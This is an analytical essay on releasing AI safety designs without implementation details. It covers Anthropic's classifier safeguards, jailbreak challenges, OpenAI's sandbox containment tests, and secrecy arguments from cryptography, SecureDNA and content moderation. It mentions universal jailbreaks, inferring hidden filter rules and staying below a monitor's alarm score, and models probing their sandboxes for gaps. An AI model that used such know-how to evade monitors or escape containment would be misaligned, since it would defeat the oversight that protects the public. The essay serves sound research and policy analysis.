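# Publishing AI Safety Designs Without Their Implementation: Misuse Risks, Benefits to Defenders and Signalling

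## What a conceptual-only release contains and what it leaves out

AI developers use safeguards to keep their systems from causing harm, such as filters that block certain requests, monitors that detect misuse, rules about who gets access, and people who review doubtful cases. The arrangement of these safeguards is the system's safety architecture. A conceptual-only release describes the architecture and the reasoning behind it but leaves out the implementation details, meaning the code, rules, settings and training data that a reader would need to run or copy the deployed version. Developers often publish in this form, and they usually justify it by saying that the details would help people who want to get past the safeguards. It is less clear how much the published part helps anyone else, and whether some of these releases do much more than show that the publisher cares about safety.

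One example is *Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2025 paper in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe a safeguard that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built to screen a model's inputs and outputs. They write in a footnote that they outline the approach but "omit certain details to preserve system security". The paper is still about fifty pages long, and much of it is far more specific than an outline.

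### How the 2025 safeguard works

The classifiers guard against people using a chatbot to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. Training one requires many examples of both, which Anthropic had a language model write.

The process starts from a set of rules in plain English, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The constitution lists restricted subjects, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. Adding examples generated from the permitted subjects improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%.

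A language model that Anthropic trained to be helpful but not to refuse requests then writes questions on all these subjects, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals. Software translates and paraphrases the remaining examples so that the classifiers train on the same content in many forms. Anthropic also adds harmless conversations from outside contractors to help keep the classifiers from blocking ordinary use.

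Training on this material turns two language models into classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's whole prompt, wrapped in a template that describes the task, and outputs its verdict as the next word. The output classifier checks the answer as it appears on the user's screen. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

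Sharma and colleagues print the formula that the output classifier learns to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\ p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the full answer of *T* tokens is harmful and 0 if it is not, and *p* is the classifier's estimate after the first *T′* tokens. The penalty L_BCE (binary cross-entropy) is large when a confident estimate is wrong. Because the formula adds up this penalty at every position, training pushes the classifier to recognise a harmful answer early. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which limits overfitting, and λ sets its strength.

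At the start of training, *p* is the score at the current token. Over the first three quarters of training, it moves gradually towards the highest score so far, because in use a single high score permanently ends the answer. Using the highest score from the start can make training unstable.

The paper contains all of this, plus the full prompt template for the input classifier, a complete rule set for chemical weapons, and an appendix of practical tips meant to "help reproduce our results". The appendix seems at odds with the footnote about security, but evidently Anthropic wanted other developers to be able to build similar classifiers without having access to Anthropic's own.

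The paper doesn't include code, trained classifiers or any of the generated training data. It explains how Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds but doesn't give the values. They tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most attacks while false alarms stayed under fixed limits. One limit was half a percentage point of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

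The paper covers two systems, and the rule set it prints is not the one that human testers attacked. Human red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tested a prototype with a different rule set, which the paper leaves out. Anthropic invited 405 of them, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would draw out answers to ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, apart from one apparent success caused by a software fault outside the classifiers. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical for commercial use. The improved version, whose rules are printed, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%, but it was tested with automated attacks rather than a new round of human ones.

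Sharma and colleagues did describe the architecture to their red teamers. Whatever they thought needed hiding, it was not the general plan.

### A redacted report and a more detailed successor

Four months later, Anthropic published a second document on the same family of safeguards, the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Its purpose was instead to argue that the company's protections meet its own standard for models that might significantly help people with a basic science education to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. Anthropic calls the report a redacted version on its first page, and says the internal version includes more proprietary company information, information that could enable threat actors, and preliminary analyses that staff are still refining.

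The public text covers more than the January paper, but in less depth. Real-time classifiers are one layer of defence. Slower, stronger classifiers check conversations afterwards for signs of misuse. Staff vet customers who need unfiltered access for legitimate work. Anthropic pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that defeat a safeguard across most questions in a field. It also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for these jailbreaks. The quickest fixes in its repair plan often take one to ten days.

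Anthropic reports its test results fairly frankly. In a public challenge with eight forbidden questions, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and four got through all eight, after about 50 hours of work on average. Anthropic says the classifiers it deployed are smaller than the ones in the challenge and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, and it does not guarantee that they are as robust.

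Anthropic refers readers to the January paper for how the classifiers work, and the report contains no formula, template or rule set. An appendix goes through the standard's requirements one at a time. The entry on threat modelling is a single line stating that the details are internal only, although an earlier chapter summarises them. In the entry on models that run in a partner's environment, Anthropic says it has documented its compliance but is withholding the documents for confidentiality.

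The January 2026 successor goes deeper into the deployed system than either document. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads an answer together with its question, after testing had exposed weaknesses in judging the two apart. That costs more computing power, so they put a cheap screen in front. The screen is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. When the probe's score passes a threshold, as happened with about 5.5% of traffic, the exchange goes to a separate classifier retrained from the model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

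$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \cdot z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \cdot z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each *z* is a logit, a score on which zero means even odds and higher means more likely harmful. Suppose the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1. The combined score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, or a probability of about 66%. The paper does not include the threshold, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether the system would block that exchange.

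Those weights belong to the production system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues also give the probe's training loss and the 16-token window over which training averages its scores. They report that the system refused 0.05% of a month's real traffic and that red teamers found one serious weakness in roughly 198,000 attempts. Like the first paper, the second omits code, training data and threshold values, but it also omits the rule set, even in a test version. It gives more detail than the first about how the safeguard computes and less about what the safeguard forbids.

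Anthropic also described the same system in a web post for general readers. The post describes a screen that uses little compute, followed by a stronger check. It includes refusal rates and a compute overhead of roughly 1%, but no formulas.

### A ladder of detail

These documents differ mainly in how far they descend from a safeguard's purpose to its working parts. The descent has seven rungs.

| Rung | What a reader learns | Sharma and colleagues, January 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Cunningham and colleagues, January 2026 |
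|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | What the safeguard must prevent, and when it is required | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture | Which parts there are and how they connect | Yes | Yes, for every layer | Yes, as deployed |
| Algorithm | How each part learns and scores | Yes | By reference to the January paper | Yes, with the deployed score weights |
| Rule set and thresholds | What the system forbids, and the score at which it acts | One test rule set; a method for thresholds | No | No |
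| Code | The software itself | No | No | No |
| Data | The examples behind the classifiers | Only how Anthropic made them | No | Only how Anthropic made them |
| Test results | How well the safeguard held up | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The order is rough, and test results fit it worst because a developer can publish them with or without anything else, and many publish none. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports on a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 releases from nine Chinese companies. Only 31 releases had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model, and nine of those had one by launch. The firm did not count general statements that a company had safety-trained or evaluated a model. It was sensible to exclude these, because a claim to have tested a model, without the results, belongs at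 the level of principle.

Some documents on this ladder are too abstract to count as conceptual-only releases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, is a policy. Under it, the company undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model heading towards the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. A reader learns when OpenAI requires safeguards and which committee advises on them, but not how any safeguard works. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of a fuller document prepared with the EU's AI Act in mind, is similarly abstract. OpenAI leaves the design of safeguards, and the evidence that they work, to separate Safeguards Reports, where a conceptual-only release is more likely to appear.

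OpenAI's account of its own computer security is easier to classify. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had described "high-level details" of the security architecture of its research supercomputers. By that description the release was conceptual-only, though the safeguard protects the company's models from theft and does not filter users' requests.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) narrowly qualifies as a conceptual-only release because it describes the parts of the design, their arrangement and the reasoning behind them. The company lists the barriers around models in training: sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines that separate it from the underlying computer, and network perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. It also explains why it relies on these barriers most during training, when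 it is least sure of a model's behaviour. The post omits configurations and the monitors' rules.

At the detailed end, the 2026 classifier paper qualifies as conceptual-only solely because the definition depends on the deployed version. A well-equipped laboratory could train a similar classifier on its own model, but it could not run Anthropic's. Because the label covers both a blog post and a paper that includes the production weights, it is a weaker guide than the rungs to what a reader could do with a release.

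### Accidents and adversaries

The readers who matter here are defenders, who build, test, regulate or rely on safeguards, and attackers, who want to defeat a safeguard or turn its design to harmful ends. Knowledge that can serve both protection and harm is dual use. Sharma and colleagues apply the term to the scientific abilities of language models, but it fits descriptions of safeguards equally well. For example, another developer can use a list of the subjects a filter blocks to decide what to cover, while an attacker can use it to learn what the filter checks for.

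Publishing the details of a safety measure is a problem only where there is an attacker. Publishing a car's key codes helps thieves, but publishing the design of its brakes does not make accidents more likely.

In August 2026, the White House chose not to publish the details of a framework for assessing the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. In Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, the columnist pointed out that nobody uses secret methods to approve drugs or secret tests for car safety, and that keeping the whole process secret does not inspire confidence. The columnist accepted that a government would want to keep offensive cyber capabilities, and defences against them, private. Both points hold because the first concerns confidence in the assessment and the second concerns misuse of cyber capabilities.

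AI safeguards often have to deal with both deliberate attacks and plain error. Anthropic's classifiers exist because some people will try to get forbidden answers, while OpenAI's monitors look for a model's mistakes as well as unsafe behaviour. A model that tries to escape its sandbox falls somewhere between the two, because there is no outside attacker, but the model itself can search for gaps. OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet. When a safeguard protects only against error, the risk that attackers would use the details is a poor reason to withhold them, though the publisher may have other reasons.

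### Why publishers withhold

Anthropic's three grounds for redacting its May 2025 report reflect different motives. Removing information that could enable threat actors is for security. Removing proprietary information is trade secrecy, which protects the company from competitors and would apply even if every reader were harmless. Preliminary analyses are left out because they are unfinished. Keeping a partner's arrangements confidential is similar to trade secrecy, but the secret may belong to someone else.

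Embarrassment is a fourth motive, though no publisher lists it. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* relays WIRED's reporting on the clearest example, a red-teaming exercise that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped run in October 2024. NIST never published the finished report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment, so the account rests on unnamed sources. Stated motives are hard to take at face value because anyone who wanted to withhold a report on weaknesses in AI systems for another reason could plausibly cite security.

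What a publisher does next can help reveal why it withheld material. Unfinished work should appear once it is finished. A trade secret can be shared with a regulator who is bound to silence, but not with a rival. Details withheld for security can be shared with trusted testers, and perhaps with rivals who face the same attackers. A publisher avoiding embarrassment would rather show the material to nobody. Anthropic's classifier documents suggest that embarrassment was not the main motive, because they include a 44% refusal rate and four people who beat all eight questions, figures that a company mainly worried about its image would have left out. But the documents don't show why other details are still missing. Anthropic gives its three grounds for withholding once, for the report as a whole, so a reader mostly cannot match a gap to a reason. Where a law limits the grounds for redaction,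 the reason for each gap also matters legally.

An outsider who has seen the full text can better judge what was left out. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, received the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Its reviewers assessed how much Anthropic had cut and whether they agreed with the publicly stated reasons. Reviewers can only do this if someone has marked the cuts. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a different Anthropic report, which had no specific redactions for the reviewers to comment on. That report still relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and a survey on the use of Anthropic's models inside the company. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

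## Which parts of a defence need to stay secret

A developer that withholds a safeguard's details for security assumes that publishing them would help attackers more than outside scrutiny would improve the safeguard. Cryptographers have argued over that assumption since the nineteenth century, and most now reject it for a system's design. They still accept secrecy for small, easily replaced items such as passwords. An AI safeguard's rule set is also small, but it is much harder to replace than a password.

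### The case against secret designs

The argument goes back to 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, set out six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders would share indefinitely. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. The system included the tables, code books and machines, but not the key, the short secret that the correspondents agree on. He argued that if too many people held a system that had to stay secret, any engagement involving one of them could compromise it. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

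Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, shortened the rule to "The enemy knows the system" (quoted in the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity*). In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers generally and called it open design. They argued that reviewers can examine an open mechanism without endangering it, that sceptical users can check for themselves whether it is good enough, and that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reproduces their text for a university course.

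The argument has four premises:

1. Mechanisms leak, because many people have to build, run and repair them.
2. A leaked mechanism is expensive to replace.
3. Mechanisms improve when outsiders examine them.
4. Keys are small, so few people need to hold them, and they are cheap to replace.

A defender should therefore rely only on the secrecy of keys, but that doesn't necessarily mean the defender should publish the mechanism. Someone can design a safeguard on the assumption that attackers know all about it and still keep the design secret. Saltzer and Schroeder note in a footnote that some people used to military security agree that a defence shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance, but would hide the design anyway because doing so makes a break-in harder and more likely to be detected.

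The premises also vary in strength. Secrets are more likely to leak from an army than from a few servers inside one company. Publication allows scrutiny but doesn't guarantee it. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, mention a well-known authentication protocol, published in 1978, that had a flaw nobody noticed for 17 years. Kerckhoffs himself had doubts about the fourth premise. He required that correspondents be able to change the key at will, but warned against counting on this during a long campaign. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, argue that people who cite him often forget the requirement about changing keys. That requirement matters a good deal for AI safeguards, because what developers keep secret is often hard to change.

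### Is a rule set a key or a mechanism?

One test is how quickly the owner can replace the secret after a leak. A computer can generate a new random key instantly, because one key works as well as another. Replacing a set of rules takes longer, because the new set must stop roughly the same harms as the old one and permit roughly the same legitimate work. The developer has to write it, check it and measure its false alarms. If the safeguard uses classifiers trained on examples generated from the rules, as Anthropic's does, the developer must also retrain them. A threshold is a single number, so it takes less time to change, but it can't move far before the system blocks too much or too little.

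Another test is how much an outsider can work out from the system's behaviour. Each refusal reveals a little of a filter's rule set, whereas an enemy can intercept any number of messages encrypted with a good cipher and learn almost nothing about its key. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, mention OpenSCHUFA, a German campaign that collected volunteers' data, including their credit scores, to reconstruct a secret credit-scoring formula.

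It also matters whether someone who knows a rule can obey it and still do the harm. Drivers can obey a speed limit only by keeping to a safer speed, but if they know where the cameras are, they can slow down there and speed everywhere else. The more closely a rule describes the harm itself, the less an attacker gains from reading it. Publishing a ban on helping someone make a nerve agent therefore helps an attacker little, whereas someone who knows the score at which a monitor raises an alarm can try to stay below it. Lists of forbidden subjects fall in between, because a reader can look for what they leave out.

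On the first two tests, a rule set is closer to a mechanism than to a key. On the third, a developer can often publish the general prohibitions safely, but the exact boundaries and the signs a detector uses are still worth hiding. How long they stay hidden depends on how quickly attackers can infer them compared with how quickly the developer replaces them.

### How long a secret rule lasts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs 3,000 attempts to learn a hidden rule well enough to predict its decisions, and that the service allows each account 200 attempts a day. Learning the rule from one account takes 15 days. If the developer replaces the rule every *R* days and the attacker needs *I* days to learn each new version, the attacker knows the current rule for this share of the time:

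$$\text{share} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{I}{R}\right)$$

| Invented case | Days to infer (*I*) | Days between replacements (*R*) | Share of time the attacker knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account, monthly replacement | 15 | 30 | 50% |
| One account, replacement every ten days | 15 | 10 | 0% |
| Ten accounts, replacement every ten days | 1.5 | 10 | 85% |
| One account, but each new rule is 80% the same as the last | 3 | 10 | 70% |
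| Published rule | 0 | 10 | 100% |

Secrecy gives complete protection in the second case. In the third, it keeps the attacker from knowing the rule only 15% of the time, although the rule is just as secret and the developer replaces it just as often. The fourth case is probably the most realistic, since a developer that wants to prevent the same harms will tend to write similar rules. A developer that needs three weeks to test a new rule can't keep to a ten-day schedule.

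Several of these quantities have counterparts in a model by the law professor Peter Swire. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) starts from the computer security slogan "no security through obscurity" and the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships", which can't both hold everywhere. The model compares how much disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. It supports the open-source camp's preference for disclosure where defenders would gain more, and the military camp's preference for secrecy where attackers would.

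Secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden tripwire may catch one burglar, but it is of little use once burglars have told each other about it. Swire therefore considers how many attacks there will be, whether attackers share what they find and whether the defender can change the defence between attacks. The variable *L*, which stands for how much an attacker learns from each attempt, is low in surveillance because people being watched get little feedback on how the watchers work. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out that the model ranks its variables only as high or low, without numbers. It can therefore show whether a factor favours secrecy or disclosure, but it can't decide close cases.

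*Re: Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) quotes a mailing-list argument about repeated attacks between Swire and the security researcher Dave Aitel. Aitel objects that anyone with a copy of a program can attack it as often as they like, so a hidden trick soon stops being hidden. Swire replies that unlimited attacks aren't always possible, for instance when the program runs on somebody else's computer. An AI company that runs its chatbot on its own servers can limit attempts and watch for suspicious ones, which helps keep a secret rule hidden for longer. If the company releases the model and its filter for download, it can do neither, and Aitel's objection holds.

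### Anderson's tie

In Swire's model, either side can win. The security engineer Ross Anderson argued in his 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that openness should make no difference under ideal conditions. His argument rests on a pattern engineers had found in large programs, where testers find the obvious flaws first and the obscure ones later. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the chance that the next test causes a failure is roughly *K/t*, where *K* depends on how good the program was to begin with.

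Now suppose that hiding the source code makes flaws λ times harder to find. If only attackers face this handicap, their chance of success falls to *K/(λt)*. But if the defenders' testers also work without the code, their *t* hours accomplish only as much as *t/λ* hours would have with it, and the advantage disappears:

$$\frac{K}{\lambda \cdot (t/\lambda)} = \frac{K}{t}$$

If secrecy makes flaws take seven times as long to find (λ = 7), a flaw that would have taken ten minutes takes 70. This slows attackers, but defenders will also have removed fewer flaws, so more remain for attackers to find.

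A conceptual-only release hinders attackers more than the developer's own testers, who can see everything. Anderson describes a similar case in which a software company's staff test with the source code before a much larger group of customers tests without it. If the staff put in *s* hours and the outsiders *u* hours, his model implies that an attacker without the code succeeds with a chance of about *K/(λs + u)*. Take invented figures of 1,000 staff hours, 100,000 outside hours and a λ of 10, so that each staff hour counts as ten outside hours. The denominator is then 110,000, compared with 101,000 if everyone could see the code, so secrecy makes the attacker's job about 9% harder. If the outsiders had tested for only 1,000 hours, the denominator would be 11,000 with secrecy and 2,000 without it, making the attacker's job more than five times harder. Withholding details therefore helps most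 when the developer does most of the useful testing itself, and helps little when it depends on outsiders.

The tie also requires testing to be random, flaws to be numerous enough for averages to work, and somebody to repair what the testers find. Anderson goes through several ways in which real systems differ:

- **Timing.** When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, checking whether it works on open code may take much less time than checking closed code.
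- **Repairs.** IBM typically fixed a mainframe flaw only on the eighth report. One supplier to whom Anderson's team gave nine months' notice spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. Openness can put pressure on a reluctant owner.
- **Focus.** Attackers can concentrate on one neglected part, whereas defenders have to cover everything.
- **Effort.** Users who benefit from each other's testing may do too little of it.
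- **Rare flaws.** If a system has a million flaws and each would take a billion hours to appear, an attacker can expect to find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who searches for a million hours has roughly a one in a thousand chance of finding that particular flaw first.

Secrecy is the better choice when a defence has a great many rare flaws. More reviewers would remove only a tiny part of the total, while hiding the design would slow every attacker down. Language-model safeguards may be in this position, because people can phrase a request in practically endless ways. The comparison is loose, though, since retraining a classifier can block many similar phrasings at once.

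Some readers took Anderson to mean that open systems are never better than closed ones. Anderson (2005) reports the dismay this caused and restates the result with its condition in the title, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

### When secrecy harms the owner

Anderson's model concerns flaws, but most people who face an AI filter are trying to get past it for ordinary reasons, and a secret rule affects them too. Ghalme and colleagues studied this problem using the example of a bank that decides on loans. Applicants can change some of the facts the bank considers, such as how many credit cards they hold, but each change takes money or effort. A bank that expects these changes can compensate by raising its standard for approval.

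In an invented example, applicants who score 50 or more will repay their loans, and anyone is willing to raise their score by up to 10 points to get one. The bank therefore sets the passing score at 60. If it announces this, everyone who starts at 50 or above reaches 60 and everyone below 50 gives up, so the bank makes no mistakes. If it keeps the passing score secret and applicants guess 58, those who start between 50 and 57 raise their scores only to 58, and those at 58 or 59 believe they have already passed. The bank turns all of them down although they would have repaid, so a guess only two points too low makes it misjudge everyone who starts between 50 and 59.

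The price of opacity is the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their estimate of the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the real one:

$$\text{POP} = \text{err}(f, \hat{f}) - \text{err}(f, f)$$

Here *f* is the bank's rule and *f̂* is the applicants' estimate of it. A positive result means that the bank would have done better to publish. Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose outcome depends on which version they respond to the enlargement set, which in the example covers everyone from 50 to 60. They prove that the price must be positive if this set is large enough:

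$$P(\text{enlargement set}) > 2\,\text{err}(f^*, f^*) + 2\varepsilon_1$$

The term *err(f\*, f\*)* is the error of the best published rule, and ε₁ is how much worse the bank's own rule does when it is public. The better the bank's rule would work if published, the more easily secrecy can make it perform worse.

They then used 20,222 records from the lending website Prosper to simulate applicants. When applicants could learn from only a few other people's results, secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 results to learn from, the drop was still about 4 points. Applicants with few social connections did worse because they had fewer outcomes to guess the rule from.

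Secrecy sometimes made the lender's decisions more accurate, because applicants' wrong guesses about the rule happened to cancel the lender's own mistakes. Ghalme and colleagues also show that a lender able to predict how people will guess can train its rule to account for those guesses, so the damage comes from the lender not knowing how people will respond.

An AI developer would not mind if someone seeking a weapon guessed wrongly about its filter. The loan results apply better to legitimate users, such as a biologist who doesn't know which wording will lead to a refusal. Even then, secrecy causes this harm only if the developer built its filter for people who know the rules. A developer that trained its filter on requests from ordinary users who didn't know the rules loses less by keeping them secret. The argument for publishing is stronger for rules that many honest people have to follow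 than for rules that concern only a few attackers.

### Facebook's moderation rules

Facebook's rules are of the first kind. In April 2018 the company published the internal guidelines its reviewers used to decide which posts to remove. Bickert (2018), the company's head of policy, wrote in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* that Facebook did this to help people understand where it draws the line and to let experts and others suggest improvements. She said the public text closely mirrored the internal one. Facebook also promised a searchable archive of later changes.

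CJR's *Facebook pulls back the curtain on what kinds of speech it tolerates* (2018) recalls that The Guardian had already published leaked documents, believed to be the internal rules, the year before. As Kerckhoffs would have expected, the guidelines were hard to keep secret, because more than 7,500 reviewers had to work from them and users could learn something about them from every removal. Continued secrecy would mainly have disadvantaged people who hadn't read the leak, including anyone who wanted to appeal against a decision under the new process that Facebook announced the day it published the guidelines.

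The risk that people will obey the letter of the rules while still doing harm is harder to dismiss. Bickert describes the policies as extremely prescriptive, so that reviewers can apply them as objectively as possible. But rules precise enough for thousands of reviewers to apply consistently also make it easier for a harasser who has read them to stay just within them. For example, the leaked rules permitted some threats of violence as long as they weren't too specific. Bickert doesn't discuss evasion, so her account can't show whether publishing the rules led to more posts of this kind.

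Facebook published its rules. The announcement says that software and users' reports help to find posts that probably break them, but not how the software works.

### SecureDNA's hazard list

SecureDNA made the opposite choice, publishing its method for checking DNA orders but hiding the list of sequences it checks for. Companies that make DNA to order can use such a list to look for dangerous sequences, such as parts of viruses that could start a pandemic. According to the MIT Media Lab, adding a newly discovered threat to a public list would also advertise it to people who might use it.

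*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips et al., 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free screening system by an international group of biologists and cryptographers. Software at the DNA company cuts an order into short pieces, disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to several keyservers. Each keyserver holds part of a secret key and applies that part. The company's software then combines the replies and removes the disguise, leaving a keyed hash, a scrambled value that nobody can compute without the key. The database stores the hazards only in this scrambled form, so it can report a match without receiving the order in readable form or revealing the list.

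In the illustrated version, any three of five keyservers can do the work together. To steal the key, an attacker would have to control three of them between one update of the key parts and the next. The keyservers also limit how many pieces a company can check, because otherwise somebody could try every possible short sequence and note the matches. This limit serves the same purpose as the cap on attempts in the worked example.

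Baum and colleagues published all of SecureDNA's code except the part that generates the database, which allowed an outside team, Sherman and colleagues, to study roughly 64,000 lines of it. They found a weakness in how the system's machines identify one another. They judged the risk of an attack to be low and proposed a repair, which SecureDNA adopted in version 1.1.0. Earlier mathematical proofs had covered the abstract cryptography but not this part of the working system. However, SecureDNA's staff told the reviewers that their main defence against people probing the database was unpublished monitoring software, so the reviewers could not check how well it worked.

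It is less clear how secret the list of hazards needs to be. An early design paper, *Cryptographic Aspects of DNA Screening*, called for keeping it as secret as possible without making the system unusable. When Sherman and colleagues presented their findings, SecureDNA's staff played down this goal, saying that public documents already describe most known hazards. Baum and colleagues noted in 2024 that every hazard then in the database was public. Sherman and colleagues still consider secrecy important and point out that a much simpler system would be enough if the list did not need to be secret.

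The list contains known hazards and a selection of their many possible variants, and considering the two separately resolves part of the disagreement. Someone trying to avoid detection would want to know which variants it includes. SecureDNA periodically replaces this selection, so it works much like a key. SecureDNA cannot replace the hazards themselves, so if a newly discovered virus leaked from the list, no update would make it secret again.

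A new hazard is therefore a very poor secret by the test of replacement, yet it is the entry with the strongest case for secrecy. Kerckhoffs was concerned with tables and machines that an enemy could use only against the cipher, but a dangerous DNA sequence could help someone do harm even if they never had to get past the screening. The same can be true of an AI developer's rule set if it names little-known methods in order to forbid them. The developer would then have reason to withhold those entries even if it published all the others.

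## How to weigh an attacker's gain against a defender's

Publishing a safety design, like publishing SecureDNA's hazard list, carries risks besides evasion. People may reuse the design for something its authors would reject, such as censorship. The design may also make AI systems more capable and bring forward the dangers its authors were worried about.

Developers who withhold details for security mostly want to prevent evasion, and omitting a filter's rules and thresholds makes evasion harder for a while. Omitting them does much less to prevent censorship or slow AI progress, because a censor or a rival laboratory mainly needs the method and can choose its own settings.

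### Reuse for censorship

Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that methods for aligning AI models, or making them behave as people intend, work whatever those intentions are. A technique that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. They accept that societies disagree about where free speech ends, and count a use as clear misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or contest the decisions.

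Much of their evidence comes from China. The internet regulator there reportedly makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", and another 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Private owners can also influence a model's answers. Elon Musk publicly promised to fix answers he disagreed with from his chatbot, Grok, and its tone changed soon afterwards.

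Ball and Hackemann also compare the resources each method needs. Filtering a model's training data takes the most computing power and expertise, and changes the model most deeply. Controls that operate while the model is running, such as hidden instructions and separate classifiers, need less of both and are easy to change, but they are superficial. Anthropic's classifiers are controls of this second kind, and their training starts from a list of rules in plain English. A government that wanted to censor a model could follow the same steps with its own list, so it would not need the deployed rules, which Anthropic withholds.

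This evidence shows that governments and companies use such methods for political control, but it is weaker evidence that publishing safety research helped them. China's government controlled news sites and search engines long before chatbots existed, and filtering text by keyword doesn't require a research paper. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that widely used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI are significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression, but does not establish whether anyone designed them that way. Ball and Hackemann write that this can happen by accident, as when Western models censor themselves in response to simplified Chinese because the Chinese government has heavily influenced the available training text. They want alignment research to continue, with better auditing, competition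 between models, public education, and more thought from researchers about how others might use their work.

An earlier dispute involved *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication*, in which the Princeton computer scientists Kulshrestha and Mayer studied how a messaging service could detect images of child sexual abuse in messages it can't read. Their system compares a kind of fingerprint of each image with fingerprints of known material, while trying to protect users' privacy. According to Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, they concluded that their experimental system was dangerous, and Apple then announced a nearly identical one. MacRumors' *University Researchers Who Built a CSAM Scanning System Urge Apple to Not* (2021) covers the public warning that followed.

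Some people welcomed the scanning proposals as a breakthrough, but civil society groups feared that scanning would quickly expand to other kinds of content, especially under pressure from foreign governments (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023). The fear is reasonable because such a system would detect any content added to its list. Apple eventually gave up its plan, and MacRumors' *Apple Provides Further Clarity on Why It Abandoned Plan to Detect CSAM* (2023) quotes Apple's director of user privacy as saying that scanning everyone's stored data would create new threats. This doesn't show that Apple got the idea from Princeton. Apple had the resources to design the system by itself and may well have done so, in which case the main effect of the academic work was to give two critics a good understanding of such systems.

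### Faster progress from safety research

The best-known argument over whether safety research speeds up AI is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is trained to give answers like those. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF to get models to do what people want. It also made models more useful as products, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

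Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defends that work in a passage quoted in Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. He argues that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. RLHF would matter more later, he argues, but by then it would also be more certain that somebody else would have developed it. He expects safety research in general to account for only a small part of progress in capabilities.

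Conjecture, an AI safety company, says it is dangerous to argue that advancing capabilities matters little if others would soon do the same work. It objects that markets become efficient only under heavy competition. If so, a valuable method could go unused for some time, and whoever develops it first does speed up capabilities progress.

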